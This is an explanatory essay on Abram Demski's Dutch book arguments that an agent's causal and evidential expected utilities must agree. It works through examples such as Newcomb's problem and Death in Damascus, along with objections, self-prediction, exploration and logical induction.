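# Abram Demski on Dutch books and the choice between causal and evidential decision theory

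## What a Dutch book shows, and where the two decision theories part

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that a rational agent must expect the same utility from an action whether it imagines being made to take the action or learning that it has taken it. If the two expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a series of bets that each look attractive when offered but together guarantee a loss.

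Demski made this case between 2017 and 2020 in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Some readers credit it instead to *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, which they date to 2018, but another LessWrong user, Jack, published that post on 21 December 2010. Jack's post is about the defence of Bayesian belief and does not compare causal and evidential decision theory. It is still a good place to start, because Demski borrowed the method of the older argument that Jack explained.

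### Betting against incoherent beliefs

Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, called credences, and that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. They also hold that the agent should revise its credences by conditioning, which means that when it learns some evidence, its new credence in each hypothesis is the one it already had in that hypothesis given the evidence. Jack asked why anyone must reason this way. The traditional answer is the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose it money whatever happens.

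Jack gives the example of a drinking challenge. A drinker has credence 0.30 in finishing ten eggnogs and credence 0.75 in passing out first, and exactly one of these must happen. A friend sells the drinker a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 for finishing, and a ticket for $0.75 that pays $1 for passing out. The drinker spends $1.05 and gets back $1 either way, losing $0.05. If the credences added up to less than 1, the friend would buy the tickets instead of selling them. Credences are exposed to a book of this kind if and only if they break the probability axioms, though checking a large set of beliefs for exposure can take a great deal of computation.

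The argument for conditioning needs bets at two different times. Suppose the drinker thinks cider and eggnog equally likely, and has credence 0.90 in finishing ten drinks if they are cider. On seeing the cider, the drinker loses confidence and lowers this credence to 0.70, although conditioning would have kept it at 0.90. Before anyone knows which drink it will be, the friend sells the drinker two tickets. One costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if the drink is cider. The other costs $0.90 and pays $1 if the drinker finishes, with a full refund if the drink is eggnog. If the drink is cider, the friend then buys back a $1 ticket on finishing at the drinker's new price of $0.70.

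| What happens | Ticket on cider | Refundable ticket on finishing | Later sale to the friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggnog | −$0.10 | refunded | no sale | −$0.10 |
| Cider, drinker finishes | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Cider, drinker fails | +$0.10 | −$0.90 | +$0.70 | −$0.10 |

The drinker has bought something at $0.90 and sold it at $0.70, and so loses $0.20, but only if the drink is cider. The small ticket on cider spreads that loss over both cases. In general, the certain loss equals the probability of the evidence times the gap between the credence that conditioning requires and the credence the agent adopts. Here that is 0.5 × $0.20, or $0.10. The friend has to know beforehand whether the drinker's new credence will be too high or too low.

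All of this rests on what Jack calls the "will-to-wager" assumption, that an agent with credence b in a hypothesis will buy a $1 bet on it at any price of $b or less, and sell one at any price of $b or more. Jack thought the assumption was a poor one if read literally. A bet at exactly $b has zero expected gain, so any transaction cost makes it a bad deal, and a sensible person can decline it. Money is also worth less the more one has. A hundred million dollars is probably not a million times as useful as a hundred, so one might refuse to stake $100 on a one-in-a-million chance of winning that much. And a person may enjoy a bet at bad odds, or prefer life without the winnings. The conclusion also depends on the assumption. One reader pointed out under the post that if agents may quote a higher price for selling than for buying, arguments of the same type support looser formalisms than probability,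 such as Dempster–Shafer belief functions.

Jack proposed treating the bets as stand-ins for decisions under uncertainty. Since nobody can avoid making decisions, every choice is then a forced selection among sets of bets from an imaginary bookmaker who charges no commission and settles them in utility. The further an agent's credences depart from the laws of probability, the more often it will pick a set that is worse by its own standards. Jack hoped that someone could turn this into a class of decision problems that non-Bayesian agents always answer badly or inconsistently, but did not construct one.

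In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a different repair. For any agent with incoherent credences, he imagines a second agent with the same credences who cares only about the monetary payoff of the transaction at hand. This second agent takes the bets and suffers an avoidable loss while trying to get as much money as possible. Its desires and its way of deciding are not at fault, so its beliefs must be, and the first agent has the same beliefs. The repair relies on a broadly Humean premise, that any set of beliefs can be combined with any set of desires, but it no longer requires supposing that real people accept bets at their credences.

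### Two expectations for one action

In a footnote, Jack worried that some of the new decision theories then being discussed on LessWrong might have their own Dutch book problems. Demski's argument concerns two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Under both, an agent should maximise expected utility, but they differ on what the agent should suppose when it considers an action. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a later LessWrong post, separates that question from how to score a gamble once the possible outcomes are known.

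Causal decision theory (CDT) is the dominant view among working decision theorists, according to the notes that open *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation in which Demski took part. A causal decision theorist chooses the action whose intervention has the highest expected utility:

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a))

The "do" marks an intervention. The agent imagines that something sets its action from outside and leaves the causes of the action, and everything else those causes produced, as they were. An evidential decision theorist (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

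edt(a) = E(U | a)

An agent's evidential expectation for an action is the utility it expects on learning that it takes that action. Its counterfactual expectation is the utility it expects on the supposition that it is made to take that action. In CDT as defined here, cdt(a) is the counterfactual expectation. Demski's 2020 post uses the name CDT more broadly, for any theory that relies on counterfactuals, whether or not it derives them from causes.

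The two numbers agree for most decisions, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, the standard example. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals the number of dollars received.

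For the evidential theorist, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

edt(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

edt(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05 percent accurate. At exactly that accuracy, the two options have equal expected value.

The causal theorist reasons that the predictor has come and gone, and that nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Let p be the agent's present credence that the million is there. Then

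cdt(one box) = p × $1,000,000

cdt(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p. Causal theorists base their argument on that comparison, since an agent who could see into the opaque box would always want the extra $1,000. Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million.

The size of the disagreement depends on what the agent believes it will choose. An agent that thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both has p = 0.5, and values taking one box at $500,000 causally and $990,000 evidentially. An agent that is almost sure it will take both boxes has p close to 0.01. Its causal and evidential values for taking both are then the same, about $11,000. The theories disagree only about taking one box, the action it does not expect to take, which is worth about $10,000 causally and $990,000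 evidentially. Demski's bets against causal decision theorists exploit this kind of gap.

### Which axioms can a bookmaker enforce?

Before he turned to CDT, Demski asked how much of decision theory an argument from certain loss can support. His survey of the foundations appeared in early 2017 (MIRI (2017) listed it among new research in its newsletter of 15 March). It starts from a circularity in the Bayesian picture. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but the theorem assumes that the lotteries follow the laws of probability. The Dutch book argument is meant to establish those laws, but it assumes that the agent already decides by expected utility.

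A reader of Jack's post had noticed the same thing years before, and was told that Leonard Savage's theorem starts from neither half. Savage derived probability and utility together from axioms about preferences between acts, but he needed some very strong assumptions about what events exist. Demski wanted to know which axioms of this sort an agent really ought to satisfy, and he sorted them into three tiers according to what goes wrong for an agent that violates them.

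The top tier contains arguments in which something bad happens to the agent, including the Dutch book argument for probability and the money pump argument for transitivity. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, it will pay a little to trade for B, a little more to trade for A, and a little more again to get C back. It now has C again but less money, and the bookmaker can repeat the trades until the agent is broke.

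The middle tier is for principles whose violation merely seems like a mistake. Demski put the independence axiom here. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers B to A should also prefer a lottery that gives B with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same lottery with A in place of B. He suspected that somebody could move the axiom up a tier, and a reader soon showed how. An agent that violates the axiom will pay a penny to get the lottery with A instead of the one with B. If A comes up, it will pay another penny to swap A for B. The agent ends up with the same prospects as in the lottery it turned down, less a penny or two.

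The lowest tier contains what Demski calls structural axioms, which theorists adopt mainly because their proofs need them. He includes continuity, which says that if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. He thought continuity was attractive only to people who already believe in expected utility. He was less sure where to rank completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. He calls it structural at one point in the survey and puts it in the middle tier at another.

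The axiom that matters most for the dispute between CDT and EDT is Richard Jeffrey's averaging axiom, which says that if propositions A and B exclude each other, the value of "A or B" lies between the value of A and the value of B. In evidential decision theory as Jeffrey formulated it, an agent has preferences directly over propositions, including propositions about its own actions. The utility of "I take one box", for example, is an average over all the ways it might be true, weighted by their probability given that it is true.

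Demski gave a tentative argument for putting this axiom in the top tier. Suppose an agent ranks "A or B" below both A and B. A bookmaker can charge it to switch from "A or B" to A, even though one of the two was already true and the agent would have been content with either. If the agent ranks "A or B" above both, the bookmaker can charge it to take the gamble "A or B", reveal which one is true, and then charge it to take the gamble again.

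Demski formalized this in a sequel, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, published by the end of May 2017. He gave the agent imaginary money and contracts that pay out if some proposition is true. A bookmaker offers the agent a series of choices, always including the option to keep what it already holds, and then tests propositions to settle the contracts. The agent regrets a game if it ends up no better off than if it had kept its starting position. A "generalized dutch-book" is a bookmaker strategy that the agent regrets however the tests come out, and strictly regrets in at least one case.

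From immunity to such strategies he derived transitivity, the averaging axiom and the laws of probability. He also derived the rule that joins probability to utility. For A and B that exclude each other,

P(A or B) × U(A or B) = P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)

He also proved the converse, that an agent whose preferences fit this rule can value the money and contracts in a way that makes it immune. The result is a version of Jeffrey's theory in which probabilities and utilities may be infinitely small or large. Demski called it "the nicest justification of evidential decision theory that I know of". He had hoped for something stranger, and conceded that such a small generalisation supported a colleague's objection that expected utility theory was already well understood and the hard problems were elsewhere.

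The theorem is a weak argument against CDT. Its agent chooses among propositions, so the value of an option is already defined as its value given that the proposition is true, and nothing in the formalism represents an intervention. A causal theorist can accept every step of the proof and reply that the set-up assumes the evidential answer.

Demski had doubts of his own. He needed a long list of assumptions about money, and had revised some of them as he went to make the proofs work. He wondered whether other definitions would have led to a significantly different decision theory. He was also uneasy that the agent must in effect forget its earlier choices and respond only to the current offer, when a real agent might notice the money pump and stop trading. In a comment, he pointed to a theory of John Quiggin's in which the bookmaker has to keep every earlier offer open, which is enough to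 block the money pump for transitivity.

### An argument without a bookmaker

A year later, Demski's doubts had grown. He wrote in *Complete Class* (Demski 2018) that his sequel had succeeded in deriving decision theory from Dutch books and money pumps alone, but that the resulting argument was "not very satisfying". The argument constrains an agent's real decisions based on the trouble it would get into in hypothetical games about money. If those games never take place, an agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to mind losing them. Demski now agreed with the philosophers who read a Dutch book as an illustration of inconsistent belief. He still thought betting was a useful practical tool, and that it might be what persuades some people to put numbers on their beliefs.

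In its place he recommended complete class theorems, which come from statistics and involve no bookmaker. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. With finitely many states and actions, every admissible rule maximizes expected value under some probability distribution over the states. Demski's example has two possible worlds and three actions. One action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, another is worth 10 and 1, and a cautious one is worth 2 in both. None of the three is at least as good as another in both worlds, but no assignment of probabilities makes the cautious action best. The cautious action is also inadmissible, because tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two gives an expected value of 5.5 in each world. An agent that accepts only admissible rules therefore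 ends up acting like a Bayesian, by taking improvements that leave it no worse off in any world.

Jesse Clifton and a co-author later examined the whole family of arguments that agents should avoid options they know to be worse, including Dutch book arguments, and concluded that such principles offer little guidance on what to do.

Newcomb's problem raises a more specific difficulty, because the theorem treats the state of the world as something the agent's choice does not affect. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each, so the evidential theorist's choice of one box is inadmissible whatever probabilities the agent assigns. An evidential theorist will object to dividing the states this way, because the agent's choice is evidence about which one is actual. Demski recognized a version of this problem in the discussion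 under his post, where he mentioned a colleague's claim that arguments of this form fail once one properly accounts for what an agent controls. He left open whether the theorem could be defended against it.

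## How Demski's bets extract a sure loss from a causal decision theorist

In October 2018, before his case against CDT involved bets, Demski asked in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* how anyone could tell a good counterfactual from a bad one. It seemed clear to him that one test was whether supposing something true led to true conclusions. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should give back ordinary arithmetic, for example, though supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 might lead to any conclusion. Likewise, an agent that understands its situation and supposes that it takes the action it actually takes should expect what actually follows.

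Demski proposed a looser rule for agents that are still learning, under which nobody should be able to correct their counterfactuals systematically. If an agent repeatedly faces nearly the same situation, its forecasts for the actions it takes should not keep missing in the same direction.

### A game the agent cannot win

Demski's example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, the opponent sees the move before replying, and the agent always gets 0. He supposes that the agent would have gotten 1 if it had made the other move. A causal agent cannot tell in advance which move would get 1, because that depends on which one it makes. It settles into picking the side it least expects to pick, and its causal expectation for each side converges to 1/2. The agent knows that it gets 0 when it plays heads and 0 when it plays tails, but it does not use that knowledge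 to decide.

Now add the option of declining to play, which is worth 1/4. An evidential agent expects 0 from either side of the coin and takes the 1/4. The causal agent prefers its imaginary 1/2, plays on, and gets 0. (Demski's post has the EDT agent chasing the 1/2, but this must be a slip, since he has just said that the EDT agent expects 0.)

Demski's colleague Sam Eisenstat, whose theorem about learning agents supplied the set-up, tends to call such environments unfair, because the payoffs depend on the agent's choice in a way that makes doing well impossible. Demski blamed the counterfactuals instead. He argued that if the opponent can see the move, the agent gets 0 however it moves, and it is wrong to say that the other side of the coin would have won. The option to decline supports his diagnosis, because an agent can do better in this game just by trusting its own record.

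The agent does poorly by forgoing 1/4 in every round, but nobody has sold it a losing set of bets. Demski suspected that a bookmaker could do so by getting the agent to place one bet in the same act as its move and another just afterwards. He was unsure of the details, but later added a note saying that the idea worked.

### Betting on survival in Damascus

Demski gave the details in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (January 2019), using a well-known problem for causal decision theorists. In *Death in Damascus*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) tell of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him as planned. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. Suppose the book is based on very reliable predictions, and the man knows all this.

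A causal theorist treats the entry in the book as already fixed. If the man is confident that he will stay in Damascus, then he is confident that the book says Damascus, and Aleppo looks safer. But once he is confident that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. The two cities look equally safe to him only when he thinks he is as likely to stay as to go. According to Schwarz's *Dicing with death*, he is then 50 percent confident that he would survive if he stayed, and likewise if he went. Yet conditional on choosing either city, he expects to die there.

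*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation to the problem and concludes that this wavering is no difficulty for causal decision theory. Demski's bets instead exploit the gap between a causal survival chance of 0.5 and an evidential one of about 0.

Demski gives the agent four options: stay or run, each with or without a side bet. The side bet costs 1 util (a unit of utility) and pays 3 if the agent survives. Because the bet is part of the act, a causal agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, and takes it. After the agent acts but before it learns anything, the bookmaker offers to pay it 0.5 utils if it agrees to pay back 3 should it survive. The agent is no longer choosing a city, so it uses its ordinary credences, which assign zero probability to its survival. It accepts because it expects to keep the 0.5 utils and owe nothing.

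| What happens | Side bet | Later deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent dies | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent survives | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The agent takes the side bet even if it foresees the later deal, because the bookmaker will offer that deal whether or not the agent has bet.

Arif Ahmed had already constructed a similar case, Psycho Insurance, in a 2014 book on evidential decision theory. An agent may press a button, which costs it $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns it $1 if the predictor foresaw the opposite. It can then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. An agent that presses and then bets loses $0.50 either way. If the agent initially thinks the predictor probably foresaw a press, CDT seems to favour pressing.

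In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz answers that the agent's opinion about the prediction should change as it deliberates. If the agent settles on not pressing, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and will expect to win $0.50 on the bet. Not pressing is the best of the stable states available to the agent, so a causal agent that always picks the best stable state avoids the loss. This answer does not help in Damascus, where neither city is a stable choice.

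Demski's correspondent Alex Appel pointed out a limitation of the 2019 version. Imagine an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. It will go left unless a cosmic ray scrambles its decision, which would make it lose a further 1,000. Its causal value for going right is −10, but its evidential value is about −1,010, because if it finds itself going right, a ray has almost certainly hit it. To exploit this gap, the bookmaker must tempt the agent to go right, perhaps with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right and no ray hits it. But the bet makes going right the agent's best option, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the gap disappears. Appel concluded that Demski had a book against CDT in Damascus, but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

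Demski responded by reversing the order of the bets. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 2 utils if a ray hits the agent and the agent goes right. The ticket is worth about two millionths of a util and costs one millionth, so the agent buys it. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for a tenth of a millionth. The agent intends to go left, which would make the ticket worthless, so it sells, for a net loss of nine-tenths of a millionth of a util.

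### The general proof

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (13 January 2019), Demski asked for a general theorem and the assumptions it would need. He supplied a proof himself in June 2020. Oesterheld and Conitzer published a related argument, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, in a philosophy journal in 2021.

The proof keeps the reversed order. Take any decision in which some action a has cdt(a) ≠ edt(a), and suppose that the agent gives a a probability above zero just before it decides. Let s be +1 if cdt(a) is the larger of the two and −1 if it is the smaller. The bookmaker draws up a bet B on these terms:

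if the agent takes a, B pays (cdt(a) − U) × s; otherwise B pays nothing

Here cdt(a) is a fixed number written into the contract, and U is the utility that the original decision turns out to yield. Whoever holds B is betting against the causal expectation and in favour of the evidential one. Before the decision, the agent values B by its ordinary conditional expectation:

P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) × s = P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

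This is always positive, so the bookmaker picks a positive amount d small enough that B is worth more than 2d to the agent, then sells B to the agent for 2d.

Then, as the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. This splits every action into two options, one in which the agent keeps B and one in which it sells. If the agent considers taking a, it now works out the value of B causally:

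(cdt(a) − E(U | do(a))) × s = (cdt(a) − cdt(a)) × s = 0

If the agent considers any other action, B is worth 0 because B pays only if the agent takes a. The agent therefore does better to sell B for d, whichever action it prefers. It has paid 2d and received d, and the two transactions in B cancel out, so it loses d for certain.

In the Damascus case, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let a be staying in Damascus, with P(a) = 0.5, cdt(a) = 0.5, edt(a) = 0 and d = 0.1. Then B works like insurance: if the agent stays, the holder gains 0.5 on death and loses 0.5 on survival. Before the decision, B is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the agent, so it buys B for 0.2. During the decision, the agent gives itself an even chance of surviving if it stays, so B's expected value is 0 and the agent sells it for 0.1.

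| What happens | Net result if the agent keeps B | Net result if it sells B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and dies | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Stays and survives | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Leaves | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An agent that leaves Damascus is right to sell B, since B has become worthless. An agent that stays makes a costly mistake by selling B for 0.1, because it is almost sure to die and B is worth 0.5. An agent that kept B when it stayed and sold it when it left would gain 0.1 on average.

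Demski took the proof to show that counterfactual and evidential expectations should agree, not that EDT is the better theory.

### Objections to the bets

A bookmaker with inside information can make a certain profit from anyone, so losing to one is not a sign of irrationality. In an extreme case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent that gives a logical truth any credence below 1 is open to a sure loss, even when it has no idea that the statement is a logical truth and a middling credence seems more reasonable. Demski successfully answers the objection that his bookmaker similarly exploits the agent's ignorance of what it will do. The bookmaker does not know either, and makes the same two offers whatever the agent is about to choose. It sets the terms using only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which are the agent's own numbers.

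Other critics thought the agent had a good reason to change its mind. They said that when it considers an action, it has in effect learned that it will take that action, and it is often sensible to sell a bet after learning something. Demski answered that the agent observes nothing new between the two offers, and that considering an action is different from knowing that one will take it. Besides, an agent that would sell the bet no matter what it learned should never have bought it.

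The numbers in the Damascus case support his claim. If the agent really learned that it was going to stay, it would condition on that fact, and the value of B would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. It would then refuse to sell for 0.1. It sells only because it treats staying as an intervention, so new information does not justify the sale.

A similar case worried Schwarz, a defender of CDT, though he wanted to work through it more slowly. In a comment under his *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a reader described an agent that picks one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in a fixed cycle. A reliable predictor has left empty the box the agent will end up with, put $100 in the box after it, and put a debt of $100 in the box before it. Whichever box the agent holds, swapping has a causal value $40 higher than keeping, so the agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box.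 Schwarz thought that if the agent picked its first box at random, then before learning which box it had, it would prefer not to swap, even though it would prefer to swap given any particular box.

A different objection is that CDT tells an agent how to choose and has no bearing on what it believes. On this view, the man in Damascus ranks his options as if he believed he had an even chance of surviving, but he never believes it. It is then unclear why he would use that probability to price a bet.

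Demski answers that the agent sells B as part of its decision. "Stay and keep B" and "stay and sell B" are options in the same decision, and a causal agent must rank them by their causal expected utilities, whatever it believes. Buying B is also a choice, but it does not set the agent's later action, so the agent can treat that action as an uncertain event and price B with its ordinary credences. This is a good reply, provided that the agent does not foresee the sale and that buying B does not affect what it does next.

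The second proviso is the weakest part of the argument. Demski assumes that buying B, a contract on the agent's own behaviour, does not change how likely the agent is to take a. One reader suggested that buying B would change the agent's expected utilities, and with them its action probabilities, until it no longer wanted to sell. The argument would then limit how far the two expectations can differ, but would not force them to be equal.

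Demski proposed shrinking the bets, perhaps to a thousandth of their size, so that they matter less to the agent than everything else at stake. He admitted that this fails if two actions are exactly tied, as they are in Damascus. The assumption still holds there for another reason. When the agent thinks the two cities equally likely, B adds nothing to the causal value of either, and selling it adds 0.1 to both, so the agent remains evenly balanced between them. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold in other decisions.

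He also argued that every Dutch book takes this kind of thing for granted, since nobody normally asks whether accepting a bet against something makes it more likely to happen. Schwarz is an exception. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, he points out that someone who is confident she will buy no bets today should not pay much for a bet on that, since buying it would make her lose. He therefore restricts the betting argument to credences that are unaffected by buying or selling the bets, and adds a premise that if those credences should obey the laws of probability, all the others should too. Demski cannot set aside bets on the agent's own actions, because his argument is entirely about them. He could add a similar premise, that a rule for decisions in which the bets are harmless must hold for all decisions, but then his argument would depend on that premise as well as on the sure loss.

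Demski also compared the agent to an imp on its shoulder that watches it and bets on what it will do, without influencing it. Ordinary Dutch book arguments apply to the imp, and Demski asked why they should not apply to the agent too. A reader pointed out that the imp never has to act, and so never reaches the point of selling B back. Demski agreed, and said he had meant the imp only as an aid to intuition. He challenged his critics to find a sensible rule that excludes scenarios like his, but conceded that his case for ignoring the influence of the bets was not fully convincing. The proof works for decisions in which the bets don't affect the agent's choice, but for other decisions Demski has only stipulated that they don't.

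## Agents that do not know what they will do

Demski's proof works only if the agent thinks, just before it decides, that it might take action a. P(a) must be above zero for two reasons. First, the evidential expectation edt(a) is an average over the cases in which the agent takes a, and if P(a) is zero there are no cases to average. Second, bet B, which pays only if the agent takes a, is worth P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| to the agent in advance, so an agent that is certain it will not take a will pay nothing for B.

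If P(a) is small but positive, the proof still works, but the sums are small. The bookmaker keeps half the price of B, so its profit is always less than half of B's value to the agent. In Newcomb's problem with the 99 percent accurate predictor, taking one box is worth about $980,000 more evidentially than causally. If the agent gives itself one chance in a thousand of taking one box, B is worth about $980, and the bookmaker can make just under $490. If the chance is one in a million, the bookmaker can make about 49 cents. For a bet of a given size, the loss is roughly proportional to P(a). Demski wrote in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a gap between the two expectations therefore becomes "smoothly more and more tenable" as the action becomes less likely, although by the traditional standard any sure loss is a failure of rationality.

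### Can the agent predict itself?

A defender of CDT can reply that the agent should give probability 1 to the action it will take and probability 0 to every other action. The agent knows how it values its options and knows that it will take the one it values most, so it should be able to work out its choice. The proof then constrains only the action the agent takes. A causal theorist can accept that cdt(a) = edt(a) for that action, since supposing something the agent is already sure of should not change anything. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent that is sure it will take both boxes still disagrees with the evidential theorist about taking one box, but nobody can sell it a bet on that disagreement.

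Demski agreed that his argument does not apply to an agent in this position. He pointed out that the defence has a drawback in the Death in Damascus problem, where a causal agent that became certain of going to either city would prefer the other. One reader suggested that such an agent might never decide at all, because it would notice each time it was about to choose, and reconsider.

Demski's main reply was that most real agents cannot predict themselves perfectly. An agent's choice may follow from facts it already knows, but working out that choice can take more computation than the agent has, which is an example of logical uncertainty. The environment can also make self-prediction impossible, for instance by giving a smaller reward for an action the more strongly the agent expected to take it. Designers can also build in uncertainty. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes every available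 action with at least a small fixed probability. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it, so if its logic is sound, it can never prove that it will not take an action.

He also argued that CDT is a theory of how any agent should choose, including agents that do not follow CDT. If it gives bad advice to an agent that is unsure of its next action, the fact that an ideal causal agent would have been sure is no defence. Causal theorists rely on the same principle when they use the smoking lesion problem against EDT. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. It is hard to see how an agent that follows either theory could be in this situation, since its choice would come from the theory, not the lesion. Demski acknowledged that Nate Soares of MIRI rejects this way of judging theories.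 Someone who agrees with Soares can dismiss the argument about advice, but must still address the problem of agents that cannot compute their own choices.

### Actions taken by accident

The source of the uncertainty also matters. In Alex Appel's cosmic-ray case, the agent intends to go left and goes right only if something scrambles its decision. Demski supposed that the agent also explores, but a thousand times less often than a ray hits it, so going right almost always means that a ray has hit it.

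Demski first tried a simpler pair of bets than the advance ticket described earlier. In the first bet, the agent agrees to pay 0.01 utils if it goes right, in return for 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The agent accepts because a ray is almost certain given that it goes right. During the decision, the bookmaker offers the agent 0.001 utils if it goes right, provided that the agent gives back the 0.02 if a ray has hit it. The agent accepts this bet too, because it now uses its causal expectations, on which a ray is very unlikely. It loses 0.009 utils if it goes right, with or without a ray, but nothing if it goes left. Demski wanted a loss in every case, so he replaced these bets with the ticket.

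Alex Mennen, another LessWrong user, objected that the proof fails if P(a) is positive only because of epsilon-exploration. Suppose the agent prefers action b, but exploration sometimes makes it take a. It buys B because of those rare cases. When it decides, it sensibly chooses to do b and sell B, since B is worthless if it does b. B has value only when exploration overrides the agent's choice, and in those cases the agent has not chosen to sell.

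Mennen next let the agent decide what to do with B if exploration makes it take a. He argued that it would keep B. The utility the agent expects from choosing a deliberately is cdt(a), so this value does not apply when the agent does a by accident. In Appel's case, going right on purpose is far better than going right because of a ray. A causal agent that distinguishes the two cases has no reason to sell its ticket cheaply. Another reader made the same point about a person who might press a button during a seizure, arguing that the seizure should count as part of the environment and that only the output of the person's decision should count as an action.

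Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects to learn something before deciding. If the terms of B use the agent's present value of cdt(a), that value may change by the time the agent decides, so B might not be worth zero then. If the terms use the later value, the agent will not buy B, because B could be worth something only if the agent took an action that looked inferior by then.

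Demski replied that the exploring agent "isn't dutch-booked, but CDT recommends a dutch book" to it. This does not convincingly answer the cosmic-ray case, because the recommendation to sell comes from valuing an accident as if it were a deliberate choice, which a causal theorist need not do. Mennen's objection limits the proof to actions that the agent might really choose. It does not help the causal theorist in Death in Damascus, where the agent goes to either city on purpose and is uncertain because it cannot settle on one.

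For actions with probability zero, Demski has a weaker argument, which requires another way to define edt(a). Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, had proposed taking the limit of the expectations of a series of agents that explore less and less. The bookmaker pays the agent a little to accept a bet on a, which the agent thinks will never take effect. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to cancel the bet for a fee. If the agent takes an action other than a, the bet is void and the bookmaker makes no profit. Of the two options "do a" and "do a and pay to cancel", however, CDT prefers the second, which includes a sure loss. Demski called this "moderately damning" but not a proper Dutch book.

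### Why some losses are unavoidable

The traditional standard, under which any sure loss is irrational, is too demanding for an agent with limited computing power. A reader of *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gave a short proof. Suppose an agent sells tickets on n statements of the form "p and not-q and r". Each ticket costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if its statement is true. A bookmaker who buys them all spends $n and profits if even one statement is true. The agent is therefore certain to lose if and only if at least one of the statements is true whatever the facts are. Checking this is as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem with no known efficient general method. No such method exists unless P = NP.

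An agent could avoid the problem by storing a probability for every possible combination of facts, since it would then only have to check that the probabilities add up to 1. But 100 yes-or-no propositions would require 2^100 entries, about 10^30. Mathematical beliefs raise the same difficulty, because an agent often cannot tell which statements are logical truths.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a standard that bounded agents can meet. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to all sentences of a formal language and improves them over time. The sentences can be about the results of long computations, or even about the algorithm's own probabilities. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, the standard requires that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. Anything that meets this standard is called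 a logical inductor, though it may still lose some bets that a cleverer reasoner would have refused. Since an agent's choice is the result of a computation, the agent can use such a method to assign probabilities to its own future actions.

This led Demski to conjecture that if an agent keeps giving an action a probability above some fixed level, its causal expectation for the action should converge to its evidential expectation. The conjecture applies to sequences of actions that can be computed efficiently. If the two expectations continued to differ, a bookmaker could exploit the difference repeatedly, and the agent's total loss would grow without limit. Demski thought a stronger version might hold even if the action's probability fell towards zero, as long as the probabilities added up to infinity over time. He did not prove either version.

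Demski also thought that an agent's causal and evidential expectations would converge for all actions if the agent cares enough about the future and knows that its environment is free of traps, meaning mistakes it could never recover from. As long as the expectations differ, such an agent has a reason to try the action and find out which is right. But an agent that is shortsighted or fears a trap may reasonably never try. His example is a kind of red door that might conceal monsters who would destroy the universe. An agent that refuses to open such doors may never learn what is behind them, and its causal and evidential expectations for opening them may differ forever. He called a belief in such a difference "potentially rational but never defensible".

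Scott Garrabrant had already described the underlying difficulty in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). Because an agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take, a logical inductor is not guaranteed to learn to choose 10 even when its only choice is between receiving 5 and receiving 10.

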